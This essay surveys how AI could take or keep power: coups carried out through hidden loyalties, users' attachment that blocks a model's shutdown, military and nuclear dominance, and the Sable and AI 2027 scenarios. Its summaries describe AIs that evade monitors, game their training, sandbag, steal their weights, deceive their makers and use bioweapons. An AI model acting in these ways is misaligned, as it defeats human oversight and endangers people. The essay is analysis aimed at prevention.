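The head of an AI company could act more secretly by having AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the government and the army were using systems loyal to him. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but this falls far short of showing that a hidden loyalty could survive years of military testing.

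Insiders could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. They might use it to find weaknesses in the constitution, plan propaganda or break into military computers. They wouldn't have to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

All this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. It also requires either one project with much better AI than its rivals or armed forces that have handed a great deal over to machines. If several institutions had equally good AI, each could use its own to detect and resist a plot.

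Many people could therefore prevent a coup before it begins. Developers can test their systems for hidden loyalties, monitor what the systems do and protect them from insider tampering. Governments can oversee the leading projects and require them to disclose what their AI can do. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could dismantle some of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they argue that he couldn't remove all of them alone. They also think many leaders will consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity.

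Afterwards, the usual ways of removing a dictator might fail. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. A dictator today also has to keep his generals and ministers content, but this one could replace them with AI. His death might not end the regime, because the AI could keep enforcing his instructions or obey a successor he had chosen.

### From a human coup to an AI takeover

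A human coup and an AI takeover might look the same to the public. One way to tell them apart is whether the AI would shut down if the new ruler ordered it to. An AI that had only helped a human seize power would obey, while one that had seized power for itself would refuse or find a way around the order.

A coup could make an AI takeover much easier. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* observes that a plotter can't easily use people to supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the plot. He must give the AI the means to seize power and trust it to hand that power over. A misaligned AI could keep that power instead. It might also leave the ruler in office for years, because a human leader would be useful in dealing with other countries. He would believe he was in charge, and the AI would obey him for as long as that suited its goals.

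Another participant suggested that a human coup might be the lesser evil, because it could end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would be worth accepting whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10 per cent. This assumes that a coup is equally likely to replace a good future and a disastrous one. The reply was that an AI that gives power to the plotter as instructed is probably well aligned, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, and the coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

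The reply is persuasive, but less so if the AI is only pretending to obey. The figure of a tenth is a guess. The post introducing the report suggests that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover.

### Winning defenders

An AI could also stay switched on because people are fond of it. The best evidence comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected most strongly to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

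On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that its newer models had improved in the ways GPT-4o's admirers had asked for (OpenAI, 2026). The protest was larger this time, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months and found that activity peaked around the final retirement.

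Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu adds that OpenAI removed the most recent version from the interface four days later but left an older one available.

GPT-4o is not known to have tried to recruit anyone. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. A misaligned AI could encourage such attachment on purpose, and an AI companion would talk to its supporters every day. The petition experiments suggest that it would be good at getting them to act, because most of the extra signatures produced by conversation came from people who already agreed.

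To protect itself this way, an AI would need admirers with more power than the company that runs it and any government that wanted it gone. Support from 0.1 per cent of users would be too little, but support from a third of voters might be enough if they relied on the AI for companionship, medical advice or income. The protection would last if the admirers included the officials who could switch the AI off, or if they won a law against switching it off that later majorities were unwilling to repeal.

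### Whether politics can still reverse course

OpenAI's second withdrawal shows that public attachment does not always protect an AI model permanently. The company gave in when users had no replacement they liked, waited until nearly all of them had moved on, and then withdrew the model despite a bigger protest. But it was replacing one AI with another, so its customers never had to manage without one. A society that wanted to give up a whole class of AI systems would face much more opposition.

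On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. These votes are good evidence that people still have the will to restrain AI. They also show that voters can restrict AI's physical expansion without agreeing about superintelligence, since people worried about electricity bills can vote the same way as people worried about extinction. Kokotajlo's fear that AI's profits will defeat every attempt to slow it down has not come true in these towns.

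Local restrictions have limited effect because a company that can't build in one county can often build in another, and limits on construction leave existing data centres running. Reversing course nationally would be far harder than blocking a planned building, because a government would have to restrict systems that people already depended on, over their developers' objections, and perhaps persuade other countries to do the same. The voters and OpenAI also faced opposition only from people. A capable AI trying to stay in operation could advise the companies, talk to the voters and draft the officials' briefings during the same campaign.

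## The military route to AI dominance

On the military route, people with the authority to remove an AI try to do so and lose, whereas on the political route none of them is willing to try. To win, the AI or the people who control it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which would most likely begin as a lead in research. An AI that does research faster than anyone else can also design better weapons and cheaper ways to build them. Whether this leads to dominance depends on how fast the lead grows compared with how fast rivals can copy the AI's advances or attack.

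### From a lead in research to a lead in weapons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. Rivals in major technologies have usually been months or a few years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the second AI project is six months behind and takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence to itself for nearly six months. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects will have similar abilities throughout. Bostrom therefore thought that one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage in a fast takeoff, but probably not in a slow one.

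*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage. With the smaller, a state could subdue its enemies in most conflicts, perhaps with new drones or a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With the larger, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", it wouldn't have to fear even those. The paper presents superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leader could make a decade of progress in a year.

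In a 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Bostrom's fast takeoff never came. He assumed, following Christiano, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. During the Industrial Revolution, new types of warship repeatedly made the best existing fleets obsolete within about a decade. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. He put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

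The historical claim is weaker than it looks. The Germany of 1939 would have had far better tanks and aircraft than anyone in 1910, but an army that is 30 years ahead still needs an economy that can support it, and Germany relied on imported fuel and materials that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same way.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. If every project gains ten ideas a year, a leader with 30 ideas that nobody else has is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up to 100 ideas a year for everyone, a rival can make up those 30 ideas in less than four months, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. A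 lead in time therefore shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader is responsible for much of that progress.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying and activism, not one that went to war with the United States. The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first. Taking over the government seems the more plausible way for a company to get an army, and it makes the military route depend on the political one.

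A reader of the review suggested an upper limit on how much power an AI would need to win. If it controlled more than half of the world's output, it could probably win with ordinary weapons, no matter how bad it was at persuasion or invention.

### Winning without an army

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far less than half the world's output. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a modest means of influencing the world, such as an internet connection, could soon build powerful technology that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. People who didn't know they were working for an AI would help make the first ones. The machines would then multiply, spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls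 this scenario a lower bound because a superintelligence could find a plan at least as good as one a human has already thought of.

The example combines several claims. Self-copying machines of this size are certainly possible in some form, because bacteria exist. It is much less certain that an AI could design ones that outperform bacteria, get the design right with little or no experimentation, and have them built before anyone noticed.

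Critics focus on the experiments that nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero could play millions of games at almost no cost, and the rules determined who had won each one. A laboratory experiment takes time, uses materials and often gives an ambiguous result. Some critics would grant that nanotechnology is possible but still expect it to need at least a year of physical tests, during which the AI would have to avoid discovery.

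Yudkowsky replies that people have underestimated AI on such problems before. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. He says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind program, learned to predict the shapes of proteins. He also argues that a smarter mind needs less evidence. In theory, each yes-or-no result can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfectly chosen tests could pick out one design from a million.

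AlphaFold is good evidence that the calculation is possible, but weaker evidence against the objection about experiments, because it learned from a very large collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The calculation about the 20 tests also gives only a limit. Someone would have to devise tests that divide the possibilities so neatly, and the AI would still have to wait for the results.

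Supply chains are the other difficulty. Armies need fuel, spare parts and food, and an AI needs electricity and chips. Machines that built themselves from air and sunlight would remove most of these needs. If an AI couldn't make such machines, it would still need people until it could run its own supply chains.

People who share Yudkowsky's fears answer that an AI wouldn't have to begin with nanotechnology, because it could steal money and hire or threaten people until it became self-sufficient. The reply is reasonable, but it describes a slower and more visible takeover, giving people more chances to notice a theft or shut down a data centre. The nanotechnology example therefore matters more to the claim that a superintelligence could win almost at once and without warning than to the claim that it could win eventually.

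### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined a narrower question in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They considered how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill every human being. They didn't estimate how likely an AI was to try.

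Vermeer's team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three ways the team thought AI might cause a nuclear war: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI might gain control of the weapons without permission.

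The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would also leave survivors. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. This might refute their hypothesis, although they found it unclear how AI would bring it about.

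In every scenario, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and couldn't happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could cause it. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits.

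The study usefully shows how much a plan to kill everyone would require, but it covers only three methods, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would find others. More importantly for the military route, an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to win. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people in a country of nearly nine million. The Dutch army was already losing, and Germany had threatened to bomb another city. Governments usually surrender when they expect to lose, while most of their people are still alive. An AI that could make such a threat credible would need much less destructive power than it would take to kill everyone, and it could decide later what to do with the survivors.

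### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Nuclear weapons are the main reason a richer or more advanced country can't impose its will on a rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can push Russia only so far before it risks a nuclear war. This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack.

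In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attacker could destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles it fired in return.

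Submarines are the hardest targets. Sea water blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the chance that at least one survived would still be nearly one in ten.

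China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and the United States already collects more images than its analysts can examine. But China and Russia can cheaply make the trucks harder to find by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud.

Missile defence has to distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone.

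Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions for the commander if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might delay the response, but the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real network without appearing to start a war. A president would also have to trust that the AI had correctly located every enemy weapon.

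Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect countries to keep finding countermeasures, as they have for 80 years. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to make a first strike safe. Lalwani adds that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", because the weaker side might not have time to respond.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that deterrence would hold, even without a fast takeoff. He thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military equipment to a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry much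 smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral objection to striking first.

His argument depends on how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender would have the advantage.

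But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. Even the tenfold fall is uncertain. He cites the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free and production cost as much as before, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since a satellite instrument that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

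A rival would also see the satellites and interceptors going up. It could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI or ask for a treaty, although Pimpale doubts the leader would have a reason to sign one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military progress has so far been slow enough for countries to protect their nuclear forces in time, and that automated research could make it too fast. On present evidence, deterrence looks likely to survive a modest lead in AI, because the attacker has to defeat every kind of weapon at once, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Deterrence might not survive a lead equivalent to decades of research, since nobody can say what sensors or weapons that would produce.

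Most of this debate is about one state disarming another. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a state able to disarm all the others without unacceptable damage to itself would have a decisive strategic advantage. A misaligned AI could gain that advantage by working for such a state until the state had won. Deterrence is also less certain to work on an AI than on a state. Russia can threaten American cities, but an AI with copies on computers in 30 countries, including Russia, has no territory to threaten. Its enemies could still threaten the power stations and chip factories it needed, but carrying out the threat would mean destroying their own.

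### What AI can already do in cyber operations

AI has advanced further in breaking into computers than in any other military skill. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

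Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, so the discovery gave no one access to anything. But it shows that AI can find serious weaknesses that specialists have missed. An army that found one in a system already in use would have good reason to keep it secret.

The flaws found in October 2026 were in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web reported that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had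 deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation.

In both cases the people who found the flaws reported them, and the defenders acted quickly. Operators of power grids and water systems may not be able to respond as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that flaws in such systems can go unrepaired for years or decades, because the systems have to run without interruption or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An AI that could attack many of them at once would have a powerful weapon, but it would still be far from a decisive strategic advantage while its enemies had nuclear forces on separate and heavily defended networks.

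A state attacked by an AI might not know whom to fight. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central need was to work out who was responsible. If officials blamed a foreign government for an AI's attack, they might start a war that left both countries less able to deal with the AI.

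### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that major powers stop any AI project before it gains a decisive advantage. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country either way, since the rival could use it to dominate other states if it stayed under control, and it might kill everybody if it didn't. Each major power therefore has a reason to disable any project that comes close to building one, and if all of them know this, none will try to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

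Sabotage could begin with spying, then secret interference, such as corrupting a model's training data so that the model performs poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Building data centres underground would take several times as long as building ordinary ones and wouldn't protect them from hackers or disloyal staff. To keep a crisis from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

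The proposal's great advantage over a voluntary pause is that a country doesn't have to trust its rivals. It applies to misaligned AI as well as to hostile governments. Hendrycks and colleagues even say that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

That last claim has less historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat that governments have been reluctant to carry out against a nuclear weapons programme may not deter a company that says it is building an office assistant.

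Another problem is that sabotage works only after a project becomes alarming and before its AI can protect itself or has spread to other computers, whereas a nuclear arsenal remains a threat for decades. If spies need three months to confirm what a project is doing, and the project needs six weeks to finish, the threat of sabotage is not credible. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would also involve no new construction for satellites to photograph. Pimpale likewise thinks sabotage would work only if a country acted early. But the country would then have weaker evidence, and if it mistook an ordinary training run for a dangerous one, it might start the war it was trying to prevent.

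Countries that fell behind would have other dangerous choices. According to an article on Lawfare, states that fear for their nuclear deterrent are likely to take great risks to preserve it. For example, they might put their forces on higher alert or let computers launch sooner after a warning. Pimpale expects some of this to happen as soon as governments believe that AI could disarm them, whether or not it can.

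Sabotage is most useful for buying time in a takeoff that lasts years and depends on large, visible data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last forever, and hope states will use it to agree on ways to check one another's projects.

### When switching off the AI means disarming

People could also give an AI military power. If an air-defence unit faced 500 drones and an officer took 30 seconds to approve each shot, approving all of them would take more than four hours. The officer would have to either let the AI choose the targets or let most of the drones through. Competition then pushes rival armies to do the same, as it did the banks with their loan officers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that governments will eventually be unable to remove AI from their forces without leaving their countries open to attack.

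At that point the AI has a kind of military dominance, even though it hasn't fired on anyone who opposed it. Officers could still have the legal authority to shut it down, and even a working off switch, but using it during a crisis would disarm their own side while the enemy's AI was still running. This is the most dangerous form of the soft point of no return, because a country might be conquered if it gave up AI in its air defences, whereas giving it up in its banks would make it poorer.

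War could speed up the process. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that even smaller wars put pressure on armies to deploy AI hastily and to let it replace people in intelligence work and decision-making. Early choices could then be hard to reverse. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and say the effect could be much smaller, or even go the other way, if AI assists commanders without replacing them.

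US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

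Even a written promise would leave much unsettled. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human involvement in nuclear decisions necessary but insufficient, because countries have agreed neither on what it means nor on how to enforce it. The Irregular Warfare Center describes three powers that are quickly building AI into their nuclear systems without a shared definition of meaningful human control. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning after an AI has detected the missiles, identified the attacker and drawn up the options. The president would be involved in the decision but would have almost no way to find out if the AI was wrong or lying. RAND's team had the same weakness in mind when it listed deception of decision-makers as a way for AI to cause a nuclear war.

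Armies can keep some of their independence by training officers to fight without AI and maintaining warning systems that don't use it. These precautions cost money and make a force slower, so governments tend to drop them when a rival seems to be gaining. Two countries might both prefer to take AI out of their missile defences but leave it in because whichever removed it first would be exposed. They would have to remove it together, and each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

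## How the speed of takeoff changes the order of the routes

The length of takeoff largely determines which of the three routes an AI would have reason to use first. If an AI runs a business that grows by 10 per cent a month, the business is about 15 per cent bigger after six weeks and about 300 times as big after five years. Political influence also takes time, since ministries would not replace their human analysts in the first month. An AI that is six weeks away from being able to defeat any army therefore gains almost nothing from commerce or lobbying, and everyone it pays or persuades is a possible witness. An AI that needs five years must meanwhile keep people from shutting it down and rivals from overtaking it, and money, chips and powerful allies would help with both.

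The slower AI is also easier to notice. Payments leave records, lobbyists hold meetings, and satellites can photograph factories. But people could see all this and draw the wrong conclusion, because a misaligned AI gathering resources looks much like a well-behaved one making money for its owners.

| Length of takeoff | Routes and their order | Point of no return | What people would see beforehand |
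|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Military, through new technology. Economic and political steps are small or absent. | Before takeoff or in its first days, while the AI runs only on its developers' computers | Impressive products and some misbehaviour in tests, in an otherwise ordinary economy |
| One or two years | Political, as the AI wins the trust of its makers and officials, then economic, then military | When the people in charge decide to keep using the AI, well before it uses force | Lost jobs, leaks, protests and official inquiries. Robot factories come later, probably too late. |
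| A decade or more | Economic, then political. Military only if somebody resists. | No clear date, and different for each institution | Nearly everything, including years of growth, scandals and repairs |

The top row assumes that a superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that need no factories. Kokotajlo doesn't rely on that assumption in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, where he describes superintelligences building a robot economy first and taking over from there. They might start with today's robots, or with unskilled workers coached by phone through construction jobs. In that scenario, an AI could become superintelligent in three weeks and still spend a couple of years on politics and industry, as in the middle row.

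### Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic develops in the near future. The story has three stages, which Yudkowsky and Soares call realization, expansion and ascension.

Realization takes one night, during which Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to see how well it solves hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book, puts the night's total at more than a trillion strings. If each string were worth one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

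After an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms can no longer detect a plan to escape. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its restrictions. It knows that Galvanic will reinforce whatever thoughts led to good answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works, and the training builds them into every later copy. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still unsolved when the book came out, but it doesn't, to avoid attention.

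Expansion begins days later, when Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, copies on the customers' networks start working together. They steal the file that contains the model and get hold of 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud or blackmail. One copy now runs unmonitored. Sable wants to make itself smarter, but it has its own alignment problem, since further training might change its goals and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller public model, Sable-mini, with one it designed itself.

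For the next two months Sable takes freelance jobs, runs scams, befriends lonely people and influences lobbyists. After another three months, rival AIs are the main threat to it. It sabotages competitors' training runs but can't reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. It then arranges the release of a virus that causes what feels like a mild cold and, about a month later, 12 kinds of cancer. Sable-mini can design a cure for each patient, so Sable can choose whom to save, and soon every GPU in the world is running Sable-mini. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and workers are so scarce that nobody resists automation any more. The cancers come back, and humanoid robots replace the people who die.

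Ascension comes three years after Sable leaves the laboratory. Sable finally understands its own thinking well enough to redesign itself without changing what it wants, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular factories, and later versions may double in number every hour. The heat from its reactors eventually boils the oceans.

Galvanic had the best chance to stop Sable. Until the copies stole the file, the company and its customers could have done so by switching off their machines. A government that knew the truth would have had at least five more months to hunt for the stolen copy and order Sable-mini off the market. The virus, Sable's first use of force, ended that chance too, because switching off Sable-mini would then have meant abandoning the patients it was treating. Both the theft and the virus came before Sable was a superintelligence.

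Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a slow version. They write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight from realization to ascension. Nearly all the story's economic and political events happen in the stage this would have skipped. Sable needed money, helpers and a weakened humanity only because it couldn't yet redesign itself.

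They also doubt that extra preparation would help much. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that a superintelligence would find a way round secure networks and strict checks on DNA laboratories, so the realistic time to stop it is before anyone creates it. This argument fits ascension better than expansion. When Sable spreads the virus, it isn't yet superintelligent and relies on a researcher at an ordinary institute. Better security at Galvanic or at that institute might have stopped or at least exposed it.

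### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to make *AI 2027* as accurate a prediction as they could, while admitting that it shows only one of many possible futures. They have since revised their dates, but this section is about the order of events. The leading company in the scenario is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm. According to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a reader's notes on the scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 working at 50 times human speed. Agent-4 cares more about its own goals than about the rules its makers gave it.

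Tests suggest that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers. In October the story leaks to the *New York Times*, Congress demands answers, and a committee of executives and officials takes charge. It must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it or slow down and perhaps lose the lead to China.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's, and the AIs use persuasion and politics to get what they want. A rapid build-up of robot factories follows. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) cites American bomber production in the Second World War as the historical model, which went from nothing to one aircraft an hour in three years. OpenBrain could plausibly buy Ford for $40 billion to get its plants. The American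 and Chinese AIs agree on a shared successor that inherits the goals of both. In 2030, when there are enough robots to manage without people, the shared successor releases biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way. The government brings the country's AI computers together, outside researchers join OpenBrain, and the company returns to designs whose reasoning people can read. They catch the misalignment and shut Agent-4 down. TBPN Digest notes that the superintelligence OpenBrain eventually builds is aligned with the committee, so a few executives and officials end up with enormous power. This prevents an AI takeover, but there is still a danger that those people will seize control.

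| Story | Last good chance to stop the AI | First use of force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, for Galvanic | Before the theft of the model, soon after its release | The virus | At least five months |
| Sable, for a government that knew the truth | Just before the virus | The virus | Almost none |
| *AI 2027*, race | The committee's vote in autumn 2027 | Biological weapons in 2030 | More than two years |
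| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same vote, which people use to stop it | None by Agent-4 | Does not apply |

The committee could still have changed its mind for some time after the vote, but it had little prospect of learning that it should.

Sable attacks before it has an economy of its own, while the AIs in *AI 2027* attack only after they have one. Both stories take about three years from the AI's appearance to the end, so speed doesn't explain the difference. The AIs in *AI 2027* can wait because their owners trust them. They get whole industries with official approval, while Sable has to keep its robots in a remote barn. Sable also fears that a rival AI will overtake it. An AI in hiding, with competitors close behind, has more reason to use force early than one with a role in government.

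### A drift with no decisive event

A takeoff of a decade or more could end in AI dominance even if no virus is released and no vote is held. Many people find slow progress reassuring. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a case in which AI reaches average human intelligence in about 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. During those fifty years, people could work with AIs as equals, test them repeatedly, and build institutions to help humans and AIs cooperate.

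Those years are valuable only if people can still remove the AI at the end of them. A country that had handed over its banks, hospitals and air defences one at a time might find that it could no longer do so, even if the AI had never threatened anyone and nobody could say when the country lost control. The AI would need force only if a government tried to take back control.

Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch a gradual path in *Why did you pick this setup?*. AI spreads through the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and things go mostly fine until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other". From that day, AIs acting together could cut humanity out if they tried. This path has a threshold, even if nobody notices it, and force may follow, whereas the drift that Christiano describes may have no threshold.

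Kokotajlo's team now wants a takeoff this slow. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the hope of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Even so, the plan expects the economy to roughly double every year, which would create dependence on AI very quickly. The plan differs from an unplanned drift into dependence mainly in its promise to keep everything reversible. That would mean paying every year to keep banks, ministries and armies able to work without AI, even as the reason for doing so became harder to see.

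### Which assumptions separate the stories

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven well-known takeover scenarios. They found that three questions were enough to tell the scenarios apart: whether AI improves suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many do, and what goals the AIs have.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs that take over | What they want | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
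| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Any goal that conflicts with ours | After the intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy | Several months | Several | Maximum production | By about the second year |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Maximum production | Once people can't stop AIs from using up what humans need |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Good results on targets that people chose | No definite point |
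| Christiano's later failure story | Slow | Many | A world that looks good to human judges | Once AIs can control what the judges see |
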